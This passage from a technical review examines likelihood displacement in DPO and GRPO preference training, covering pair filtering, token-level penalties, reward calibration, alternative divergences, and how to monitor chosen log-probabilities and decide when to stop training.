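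| Harmlessness, Pythia-2.8B | 69% | 64% | 65% |
| Harmlessness, Llama-2-7B | 72% | 67% | 66% |
| Helpfulness, Phi-1.5 | 76% | 71% | 72% |
| Helpfulness, Pythia-2.8B | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Helpfulness, Llama-2-7B | 80% | 76% | 78% |

The dissimilar half beat the random half in all six comparisons, by 1 to 5 points. The similar half did better than random three times and worse three times, which does not support the paper's claim that similar pairs hurt. Each figure is based on 100 prompts, so its 90% margin of error is about 7 points. (The paper gives this margin as 0.0074, which is inconsistent with its standard errors of 0.042 to 0.045.) No single difference is convincing, but the dissimilar half's consistent lead over the random half is some evidence for dropping similar pairs.

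Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to better labels. They had GPT-4 relabel 200 pairs from each subset, and it agreed with the original labels more often for dissimilar pairs than for similar ones. Wrong labels teach the model to prefer the worse response, but displacement can occur even when the labels are right. The trial can't separate these problems because it measured only margin, test loss and win rate, none of which reveals displacement. If similar pairs with carefully checked labels still did worse in training than dissimilar ones, label errors could not be the reason.

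### Splitting pairs by likelihood

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* presents ComPO, a method for learning from pairs that its authors consider unsuitable for DPO. They call a pair noisy if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by 3 or less, whether or not the label is correct. They run DPO on the remaining "clean" pairs, then train on the noisy pairs with another method. They also ran DPO on all the pairs, so comparing the two DPO runs tests the effect of filtering. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

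| Starting model | DPO, all pairs | DPO, clean pairs | DPO, clean pairs, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.71% | 9.41% | 11.66% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.14% | 23.89% | 26.17% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.14% | 4.28% | 5.39% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.59% | 32.92% | 35.79% |

Filtering alone changed the win rate by at most a third of a point, up for the Llama models and down for the Mistral ones. On Arena-Hard, which compares answers with GPT-4's and does not adjust for length, no model's score changed by more than 0.2 points. The trial did not include a random subset of equal size for comparison, and the paper's main text does not give the share of pairs removed, so the close pairs might have been harmful, useless or too few to matter. The paper reports log-probabilities for only one pair per model, and only after ComPO, so it does not show whether filtering reduced displacement.

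The authors conclude that the likelihood margin is an imperfect measure of ambiguity and suggest that CHES might separate pairs better, but they did not try it. The margin uses total log-probabilities, so the filter keeps a pair of 300-token responses even if they differ by only slightly more than 0.01 per token on average. The margin can also be large when the responses mean the same thing. If a model gave "No" a probability of 0.85 and "Never" 0.01, their log-probabilities would differ by 4.4, and the filter would keep the kind of pair that caused catastrophic displacement in the single-token runs.

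ComPO updates a model by testing random changes to its weights instead of using the gradient of a preference loss. The developer adds a small random change to the weights of the output layer and checks whether the chosen response became more probable and the rejected one less probable. After 1,600 or more trials, the developer moves the weights toward the changes that passed and away from those that failed. Updates are small because the developer discards most entries of the combined change, so only about 1% of the output layer is updated, and skips the update if too few trials pass. A change that lowers the chosen response's probability always counts as a failure, so the method selects against displacement directly.

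ComPO used only 100 noisy pairs, which appear to have added 1 to 3 points in the table. However, the table's figure for Mistral-7B Instruct matches the best of five runs reported elsewhere in the paper. The mean of those runs was 25.02%, which is 0.9 points above ordinary DPO rather than 2.0. On Arena-Hard, the same model fell from 14.4% to 10.5%, possibly because its answers became shorter. A Mistral model trained with DPO on all the pairs and then with ComPO reached 27.03%, against 27.14% when DPO used only the clean pairs, so keeping noisy pairs out of DPO apparently made no difference. Running ComPO on 100 clean pairs would show whether the gains come from the noisy pairs or from the method.

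### What close pairs can teach

Filtering out pairs of similar responses may remove the examples that teach the most precise distinctions. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may match until one drops a minus sign, and the model should learn that difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that similar examples can teach a more precise boundary between good and bad answers, but are also harder to label and may be unrepresentative.

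The objection applies to pairs that are close in wording but far apart in quality. A developer can also filter by reward margin, which here means the difference in quality between the two responses as judged by people or a reward model. Llama 3's developers filtered in a similar way using their annotators' ratings, and Zhang and colleagues dropped Reddit pairs whose vote scores differed by a factor of less than 1.5. Filtering by reward margin keeps some pairs that filtering by similarity would remove, and removes some that it would keep.

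| Pair | Filter by similarity | Filter by reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in different words | Drop | Drop |
| Correct solution and one with a single wrong step | Drop | Keep |
| Two equally good essays with different arguments | Keep | Drop |
| Helpful answer and an irrelevant one | Keep | Keep |

The mathematics pair is the hard case because a similarity filter would remove it, while DCRM, which gives high scores to pairs that differ greatly in quality but little in wording, would rank it near the top.

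Difficulty has several meanings, so it does not by itself determine which pairs to select. REAL recommends easy pairs, which it defines as those with dissimilar embeddings. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* attributes squeezing to easy negatives, which are rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. Both papers could be right, because a rejected response can be very different from the chosen one and still be fairly probable.

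In mathematics, a developer can often check the final answer automatically, so mislabeling is a weaker reason to drop close pairs. The remaining reason is that DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected solution, including the correct steps before the mistake, and so may lower the probability of the same steps in the chosen solution. This is as much a reason to penalize the rejected solution more selectively as it is to remove the pair.

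### Penalizing only some tokens of a wrong answer

The best evidence on this comes from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that developers often use for mathematics. The model answers each question several times, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. The less common result gets the larger weight. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training heavily penalizes a nearly correct answer to an easy question.

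Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for displacement in this setting in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each question with some right and some wrong answers, they made one update from the same starting model and measured the average change in the log-probability of the right answers. It barely rose on many questions and fell on some. They call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties on wrong answers, the log-probability of the right answers usually rose much more.

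The right answers gained the least likelihood when the wrong ones were nearly right or gave the correct result in the wrong format. For example, one question asked how many odd primes there are below 30. The right answer listed all nine, while the wrong one followed almost the same steps but left out 29 and gave eight. Ordinary GRPO penalizes the wrong answer for correctly using "odd", "prime" and "intersection" as strongly as for leaving out 29.

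Dropping all penalties for wrong answers is not a good solution either. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on right answers, it averaged 39.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% under ordinary GRPO. Penalizing wrong answers seems to help, although this comparison does not isolate the effect of penalizing those that are close to correct.

To find the questions at risk, Deng and colleagues extended the theorem behind CHES to groups of answers. Their score compares hidden embeddings, as CHES does, but keeps the coefficients that CHES sets to one. They ranked questions by this score and checked the ranking against measured changes in log-probability.

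| Model | Questions | Overlap between the top ten by score and the ten with the smallest gains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 57 | 50% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47 | 60% | 21.3% |

This tests the score on single questions, which the percentile experiment with CHES did not do. But it covers only one update, where a score based on the first-order change should do best. Deng and colleagues compared the score with a random ranking, so the result does not show whether keeping the coefficients helped or whether answer length would have been an equally good predictor.

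They object to discarding the flagged samples because it wastes data and does nothing for questions where the right answers rise too little. Their alternative, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token of a wrong answer separately:

score of token j in a wrong answer = Σ_k α(k, j) ⟨h+_k, h−_j⟩

The sum is over every token k in all the correct answers to the same question. The symbols h and α are defined as in the theorem behind CHES. The higher the score, the more penalizing token j should lower the probability of the correct answers. Deng and colleagues reduce the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold, which they set from how much the correct answers influence one another.

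In one-update tests, removing the penalty on the selected tokens entirely increased the likelihood of the right answers more than ordinary GRPO did on all the samples tested. Removing the penalty on an equal number of random tokens helped only a little, so selecting tokens by score had a benefit beyond reducing the total penalty. The refusal trial with CHES had no comparable control.

The benchmark evidence is weaker. Averages over five benchmarks rose for each model.

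| Model | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9% | 36.3% |

Qwen2.5-3B had the largest gain, which came from two small benchmarks. The model solved one more of the 30 problems in AIME24 and five more of the 40 in AMC. On the three larger benchmarks, it gained 0.4 points on one and lost 1.0 and 3.1 points on the others. These results could reflect a real improvement or luck.

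*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call tools such as search engines. Its theorem shows that displacement is worse when the wrong actions have embeddings similar to the right ones, or when the model already gave the wrong actions a low probability. The second condition is close to Ren and Sutherland's squeezing account, so the theorem combines the two competing explanations from work on DPO.

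A developer using DPO could score the tokens of a rejected response in the same way, but would need a different threshold because each pair has only one chosen response. This approach would be narrower than the masking in *TD-DPO*, which removed every shared token from both responses and made results worse. NTHR leaves the right answers unchanged and reduces penalties only on tokens with high scores.

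### Rebalancing the two pushes

The developer can also keep every pair and every token and change the relative strength of the two pushes. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write the update for any loss on a preference pair as

d+ g+ − d− g−

where g+ and g− are the gradients from the gradient test, and d+ and d− are weights that depend on the loss. In DPO the two weights are always equal. Let k be the length of g− divided by the length of g+, and let ρ be the cosine between them. If ρ is positive, a small step leaves the chosen log-probability level or rising and the rejected one level or falling when

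ρk ≤ d+/d− ≤ k/ρ

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Both log-probabilities fall when the ratio is below the band and rise when it is above. For DPO, the ratio is 1, and comparing it with the lower limit is equivalent to the gradient test. If the rejected gradient is twice as long as the chosen one and the cosine between them is 0.8, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio is below that, so DPO lowers the chosen log-probability.

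Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients so that d+/d− equals k, which lies inside the band whatever the cosine. In the first-order theory, therefore, no single pair has to lower its own chosen log-probability, however similar its responses are, so filtering is unnecessary. An SFT term also raises d+/d−, but by an amount that grows as DPO's gradient shrinks, so it can overshoot. Chen and colleagues saw this with CPO, which includes an SFT term and often raised both log-probabilities.

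In practice, reward calibration is less exact. To save compute, Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient lengths from the output layer or the last trainable layers. They also average the ratios over many updates because the estimates are noisy. The correction therefore suits a typical pair, and a pair with an unusually long rejected gradient could still lose chosen log-probability. The theory also leaves out how pairs affect one another. Even so, in models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B, the chosen log-probability held steady more often with calibration while the rejected one fell. Calibration added little training time, lengthening a Mistral-7B run from about 11 hours to 11.4.

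The headline gain on benchmarks is hard to interpret. Mistral-7B averaged 24.3 over six benchmarks after ordinary DPO and 36.4 with calibration. But the ordinary DPO model scored close to chance on ARC (22.7) and MMLU-Pro (11.7), while its 37.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, matched the unaffected models. A model trained with a different loss, DDRO, had the same scores as the ordinary DPO model on ARC, MMLU-Pro and a third benchmark. A fault in training or evaluation may explain these numbers better than displacement does. For the other five losses on Mistral-7B, calibration changed the average by between −0.05 and +0.39 points, and for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B it added 0.48.

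The evidence for a modest benefit is cleaner for Pythia-2.8B. Its mean score on four benchmarks rose from 26.9 under DPO to 28.4–29.0 in runs with five different amounts of averaging.

Reward calibration does not correct wrong labels. If the annotator picked the worse response, the method protects that response from displacement too. REAL addresses this problem, so a developer might have reason to use both methods.

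### Replacing the KL penalty

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* traces displacement to the penalty that keeps the trained model near the reference model. DPO is derived with the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, as this penalty. It is the sum of πref · f(t) over all responses, where t is a response's new probability divided by its reference probability and f(t) = t ln t.

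The paper proves that the same DPO loss also follows from a problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, so probability can move to all other responses without penalty. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, every optimal solution lowers the probability of the dataset's responses, including the chosen ones. The ratio of each response's probability to its reference probability ends up no higher than the value that minimizes f. For f(t) = t ln t, that value is 1/e, or about 37%, so the log-probability falls to at least 1 below its reference value.

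The function f should therefore be smallest at t = 1 or above. The SquaredPO loss meets this condition with f(t) = (ln t)²/2. This removes the guaranteed fall to 37%, but the probability can still fall. According to the paper, the condition is necessary but not known to be sufficient.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's.

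| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage that DPO did in later epochs, but it never produced summaries much better than the starting model's. After one epoch, the two methods were about level on AlpacaEval 2, with length-adjusted scores of 29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO. The experiments used standard DPO settings, which were not tuned for SquaredPO.

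They suggest that SquaredPO works because its penalty on a chosen response grows as that response loses probability. Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests another explanation. In SquaredPO, the weight on a response's gradient is proportional to (1 − z)e^(−z), where z is the change in the response's log-probability since training began. If the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 1 and the rejected one's by 3, the rejected gradient has about 15 times the weight of the chosen one. The chosen response is then more likely to fall further than it would be under DPO, which weights the two gradients equally.

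But SquaredPO also stops pushing much sooner. At the β of 0.01 used in these runs, if the rejected log-probability has fallen by 6 and the chosen one has not changed, DPO still pushes with 97% of its initial strength, while SquaredPO's push is almost zero. Stopping early would explain both why there were no extreme falls and why the improvement over the starting model was small. If so, ordinary DPO with fewer updates might achieve a similar result, and a fair test of SquaredPO would compare the two at the same fall in rejected log-probability.

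## Watching the chosen log-probability during training

Scores computed before training can be wrong, and corrections such as reward calibration are only approximate, so a developer still needs to watch the chosen log-probability during training. This takes almost no extra compute because every DPO step already calculates the log-probabilities of both responses under the current and reference models. The results are harder to interpret, because the chosen log-probability can fall while the model improves, and its average can stay level while some chosen responses become far less probable.

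### What to log

Developers often log DPO's implicit reward, β ln [π(y|x)/πref(y|x)], which is β times the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model.

When the reference is the starting model, every implicit reward begins at zero. After that, the reward is positive if the response has become more probable since training began and negative if it has become less probable. The margin is the chosen reward minus the rejected reward, and preference accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin.

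The table gives these quantities for the earlier DPO loss example, with β = 0.1. The chosen and rejected responses start with log-probabilities of −20 and −22.

| | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Chosen falls to −25, rejected to −40 | −0.5 | −1.8 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Chosen rises to −17, rejected falls to −32 | +0.3 | −1.0 | 1.3 | Yes |

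The DPO loss for a pair is −ln σ(margin), so the margin can't reveal displacement any better than the loss can. Accuracy contains even less information, since a pair counts as correct whenever its margin is above zero. Margin and accuracy can both improve throughout a run in which every chosen response becomes less probable. The last two rows have the same margin and both count as correct, but the chosen reward is negative in one and positive in the other.

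The size of a reward depends on β. A chosen reward of −0.5 means that the log-probability fell by 5 if β is 0.1, but by 50 if β is 0.01. To compare runs with different values of β, developers need to divide the rewards by β or record the log-probabilities themselves.

The reference model can also change between rounds of training. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model in several rounds and uses the previous round's model as the reference each time, so all implicit rewards return to zero at the start of a round. A response whose log-probability fell by 20 in each of three rounds would have lost 60 in total, but no single round's training log would show a drop of more than 20. Saving the original model's log-probabilities for a fixed set of pairs makes it possible to measure the total drop.

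### Choices that change the reading

The average total log-probability and the average per-token log-probability of chosen responses can move in opposite directions, because long responses dominate the average of totals. Suppose a 400-token chosen response gains 0.05 per token and a 20-token one loses 0.5 per token. Their totals change by +20 and −10, an average of +5, but the average of their per-token changes is −0.225. Totals are suitable for checking the theory, because DPO uses them. Per-token values make it easier to notice damage to short responses, such as refusals.

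In a run with one pass over the data, the training log records each pair's reward only once, just before the update that uses that pair. A falling curve therefore shows the effect of earlier updates on pairs the model has not yet trained on. To measure the effect on pairs it has trained on, the developer has to score them again afterward.

It is practical to score the same few hundred training pairs and few hundred held-out pairs at regular intervals. If the chosen log-probability falls only on the training pairs, the damage may be limited to those responses. If it also falls on the held-out pairs, training has changed how the model responds more generally. Using the same pairs each time removes the noise caused by differences in response length between batches.

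The average can be misleading. Suppose a developer tracks 1,000 pairs, of which 900 concern ordinary requests and 100 each contain two refusals of an unsafe request. The table shows the changes in log-probability after some training with β = 0.1.

| Pairs | Number | Mean change, chosen | Mean change, rejected | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 900 | +2 | −10 | 1.2 |
| Two refusals | 100 | −18 | −30 | 1.2 |
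| All | 1,000 | 0 | −12 | 1.2 |

The mean chosen log-probability has not changed, and the margin is well above zero in both groups. If every pair is close to its group's mean, accuracy is 100%. Yet the chosen refusals have become about 65 million times less probable. Logging the fifth percentile of the changes, or the share of chosen responses that have become less probable, would reveal this fall. Plotting a separate curve for each type of pair would also show which group it occurred in.

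Developers who have computed CHES scores can group the pairs by score instead. If the chosen log-probability falls most in the high-scoring group, that supports using the score on this model and dataset. Otherwise, they have reason not to filter by it.

### A falling curve in mathematics training

Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K. In the first round, the model wrote 30 solutions to each problem. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They trained with β = 0.1, a learning rate of 7e-7 and batches of 16, for up to 5,000 steps.

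The chosen log-probability fell under ordinary DPO, especially after SFT on the chosen solutions. It rose when the loss included an SFT term. The gap between chosen and rejected log-probabilities kept widening in both cases.

| Training in the first round | Chosen log-probability | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.6% |
| DPO | Fell | 61.8% |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | Fell, more clearly | 60.3% |
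| SFT on chosen solutions only | Rose | 65.2% |
| DPO with SFT term | Rose | 73.1% |

DPO made the model more accurate even though the correct solutions in the training data became less probable. A falling chosen log-probability therefore doesn't prove that training is doing net harm, even in mathematics, where most alternatives to a correct solution are wrong. But the model did much better when the chosen log-probability rose and the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities also widened. SFT alone made both correct and incorrect solutions more probable and gave a smaller improvement.

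The SFT term also trains the model directly on correct solutions, which helps by itself, so preventing displacement can't account for all of its 11-point advantage over ordinary DPO.

### A rise followed by a decline

In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. They trained InternVL3-14B-Instruct for one pass over about 320,000 private preference pairs in batches of 32 (about 10,000 updates), with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-6.

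Under ordinary DPO, the chosen reward rose until about step 1,000, then declined and ended near +2, while the rejected reward ended near −25. The paper's own method, ACPO, weakens the push on the rejected response once a pair reaches a target margin that depends on its length. With ACPO, the chosen reward settled near +10 and the rejected reward near −20.

Huang and colleagues describe the DPO curve as likelihood displacement, but a reward of +2 means that the chosen responses were still more probable on average than under the reference model. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the model before and after training, and by that definition there was none on average. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell only relative to its peak during training.

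The size of the change is uncertain because the plotted rewards may omit β. If they include it, with β = 0.1, a reward of +2 should mean that the log-probability rose by 20. But a reward margin of 27 would then shrink DPO's gradient on a typical pair almost to zero, so it is hard to see how ordinary training would reach that margin. Huang and colleagues also interpret a reward of 0.1 per token as making each token 1.105 times more probable, which is correct only if the reward omits β. If their plots omit it too, the log-probability rose by only 2.

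The DPO model became slightly worse on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are absent from an image. Its score fell from 88.5 to 86.9, whereas ACPO's rose to 89.2. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO lowering the probability of descriptions that match the image. Testing the DPO checkpoint from step 1,000 on POPE would help check this explanation, which implies that the model should have scored better before the chosen reward declined. However, DPO raised the score on an instruction-following test from 0.48 to 0.50.

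### Outlier tokens

A response's total log-probability can fall because many tokens each lose a little or because a few lose a lot. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each token's log-probability changed after one pass of DPO on UltraFeedback. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction. But the token that fell furthest in a response typically lost about 10, which is enough by itself to make the whole response about 22,000 times less probable.

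They give more detailed figures for two other models and classify tokens whose log-probability fell by more than 2 under DPO as outliers. The shares in the last row are calculated from the other figures.

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Response tokens measured | 58,655 | 55,261 |
| Mean change per token | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Outliers | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Mean change per outlier | −4.1 | −5.9 |
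| Outliers' share of the net fall | 68% | 68% |

Im and colleagues conclude that displacement mainly affects a limited number of tokens, which would explain how DPO can improve a model's answers while making the preferred responses less probable. The 68% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Tokens selected because they fell furthest will always account for a large share of the net fall, since rises and falls among the other tokens partly cancel. If each model's changes followed a bell curve with their observed mean and spread, tokens whose log-probability fell by more than 2 would still account for about 44% of the net fall in Mistral and over 100% in OLMo.

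Looking at which tokens fell is more informative. Of the 1,016 outliers in OLMo, about a fifth were line breaks or other whitespace, and another 37 were end-of-text markers. If a model stops putting a blank line between paragraphs, the old response can become thousands of times less probable without any change in the content of what the model writes. But a single token can also reverse the meaning of an answer, as the switch from "No" to "Yes" did in the single-token runs. A developer who finds a steep fall should read the affected tokens in context before deciding whether it matters.

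Im and colleagues suggest that outliers arise because low-probability tokens dominate the gradient. This can happen in mostly predictable text, because improbable tokens have much larger gradients with respect to the logits than tokens the model predicts with near certainty. But they overstate the effect when they describe a token's contribution as inversely proportional to its probability. The gradient of a token's probability shrinks along with the probability, which largely cancels this inverse scaling. A token with probability one in ten million therefore has almost the same gradient with respect to the logits as one with probability one in a hundred.

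### Why a fall may be expected

According to Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, the chosen log-probability should decrease in the usual training sequence, where developers first use SFT on the chosen responses and then run DPO. Their argument starts from an identity about responses sampled from the reference model:

average of β ln [π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] = −β KL(πref‖π)

The KL divergence on the right is zero if the two models are the same and positive otherwise, so any change to the model lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's own samples. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and training changes this to 80% for the better answer and 20% for the worse one. Their log-probabilities change by +0.47 and −0.92. The reference model produces both answers equally often, so the average falls by 0.22 even though the model has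 improved.

If SFT trains the reference model to imitate the chosen responses perfectly, those responses are typical samples from the reference, and their average log-probability has to fall during preference training. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B on the TL;DR summarization data. When they used SFT first, the chosen and rejected rewards both declined while the margin grew. Without SFT, the chosen reward stayed above zero. In the curves from Pang and colleagues, the chosen log-probability also fell more clearly after SFT on the chosen solutions.

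The argument depends on how closely SFT matches the chosen responses, and a short SFT phase may not match them well. For on-policy pairs, where the reference model generated both responses, the argument implies only that the average log-probability across chosen and rejected responses must fall. The chosen log-probability can still rise if the rejected one falls by more.

Even where the argument applies fully, it doesn't establish how large a fall is acceptable. The fall equals the KL divergence, so it measures how far training has moved the model from the reference, regardless of whether the change is good or bad. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that DPO then moves probability from all the responses in the data to responses outside it, which could cause overfitting.

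Im and colleagues' results also suggest that a larger fall need not mean a worse model. They added a penalty to a length-normalized version of DPO that discourages changes in the combined probability of the two responses. This kept the chosen likelihood fairly steady on Llama, but the mean fall per token was larger than under ordinary DPO on Mistral (0.48) and OLMo (0.38). Both of these models still scored better than their ordinary DPO counterparts on AlpacaEval 2 and on average across seven general benchmarks. The new method used learning rates about three times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but it shows that a model can score better even when its chosen likelihood falls further.

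### When a higher likelihood stops helping

Over-optimization occurs when the training objective keeps improving while the model gets worse at what developers want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for DPO and two related methods in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) asked whether keeping the chosen likelihood high would prevent over-optimization.

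They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a larger private dataset. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings of each. The hinge loss stops pushing the two responses in a pair apart once the gap between them is large enough. During training, they measured the mean per-token log-probability of chosen responses on validation data. They also used a reward model to compare their models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

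The best scores usually occurred at a moderate chosen log-probability. A curve with a single peak or trough fitted the results with about a quarter less error than a straight line for both model sizes. The largest gaps between chosen and rejected responses did not give the best scores. Adding an SFT term had little effect on the scores unless it changed the chosen likelihood, and raising that likelihood too far could make the model worse.

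Shi and colleagues attribute this to diversity. In their account, a slight fall in the chosen likelihood lets the model use other good wordings, while a larger fall leads it to produce text that people dislike. The evidence for a causal link is limited because the chosen likelihood and answer quality both change during training. A model may improve early in a run for other reasons while the chosen responses lose probability. The best chosen likelihood also depends on the task. On two sets of factual questions, models with a higher chosen likelihood did better.

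Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that the chosen log-probability has fallen too far. One is the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. In the DPO and IPO runs, this entropy rose and then fell, and it often began to fall when answer quality began to decline. A simplified example with two possible tokens shows how entropy can rise and then fall while the chosen token steadily loses probability.

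| Probability of chosen token | Probability of other token | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

As the chosen token's probability drops toward the other token's, entropy rises. Once the other token becomes more likely, entropy falls again. But entropy also falls when a model becomes more confident in a good answer, so a developer has to read entropy alongside the chosen log-probability.

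The other warning sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most probable tokens. In the hinge-loss runs, entropy kept rising, but this total fell as answers got worse. If it dropped from 98% to 90%, a 200-token answer sampled without restrictions would contain about 20 tokens from outside the top ten instead of 4. According to Shi and colleagues, such randomness can make a model switch languages mid-answer.

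### Finding where the probability went

These curves don't show which responses gained probability. If the log-probability of a chosen refusal falls from −10 to −28, the curves look the same whether the model now refuses in different words or complies. Even entropy shows only how concentrated the probabilities are, not which responses are most likely.

The most direct check is to generate answers to a fixed set of prompts at several checkpoints and grade them. For a safety dataset, the developer would measure the refusal rate on unsafe requests, and also on harmless ones to catch a model that refuses everything. For mathematics, checking the final answers automatically would be enough. Reading some of the outputs also helps catch problems the grader misses, such as repetition.

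Sampling works well for finding common changes but can miss rare ones. With 200 prompts, a refusal rate near 70% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If 1% of answers are harmful, there is a 13% chance that 200 samples include no harmful answers.

Probe prompts can help the developer track rare responses. The developer writes several possible answers in advance, including paraphrases of the preferred answer and answers with the opposite meaning, then tracks the log-probability of each. This shows whether a harmful answer has gone from one in a million to one in a thousand, while it is still unlikely to appear in a small sample. For prompts with one-word answers, the developer can list the tokens that gained the most probability, as Razin and colleagues did. For longer answers, probes cover only the wordings the developer thought to include, so they work best alongside sampling.

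### Pilot runs and stopping rules

After scoring the pairs, a short pilot run is a useful check before training on all of them. The developer trains on a random sample of the data with the planned loss, batch size and learning rate, then measures the chosen log-probability by score group and grades some sampled answers. To test a filter, the developer would run one pilot on filtered pairs and, as the control that the refusal trial lacked, another on the same number of random pairs for the same number of updates.

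The right length for a pilot is hard to know in advance. In the refusal trial by Razin and colleagues, 12 updates were enough to cause serious harm. In the run by Huang and colleagues, a pilot of fewer than 1,000 updates would have shown only a rising chosen reward and missed the later decline. Problems in a pilot are therefore a good reason to change the data or settings, but their absence is only weak evidence that the full run will go well.

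The learning rate schedule can also make a pilot misleading. Shi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 128 steps, so a 100-step pilot with the same schedule would have ended before reaching the full rate. Repeating a small sample many times doesn't replace a longer run, because the model sees fewer different pairs and the interactions between them change. The simplest approach may be to start the full run, save checkpoints often and examine the early ones before continuing.

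Ideally, developers would have a rule for when to stop training, such as when the chosen log-probability has fallen by a set amount. A limited search found no study that had validated such a rule, though one may exist. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold, but do not propose a value or test one on new runs. A turning point is also easier to recognize afterward than as it happens, because measurements are noisy and a brief dip may reverse.

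To validate a threshold, researchers would choose it on one set of runs and apply it unchanged to other models and datasets. They would then compare the model at the stopping point with the best checkpoint from the same run and with one saved after a fixed number of steps. A threshold on total log-probability probably wouldn't transfer well, because the same total drop is a much larger drop per token for a 20-token refusal than for a 500-token essay.

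Pang and colleagues did not need such a rule because they chose the checkpoint with the best results on 1,000 held-out training problems. When developers can measure the outcome they want, that measurement is a better basis for stopping than any log-probability. They can still use the curves to decide when to run the test, since grading answers at every step would take far too much compute.
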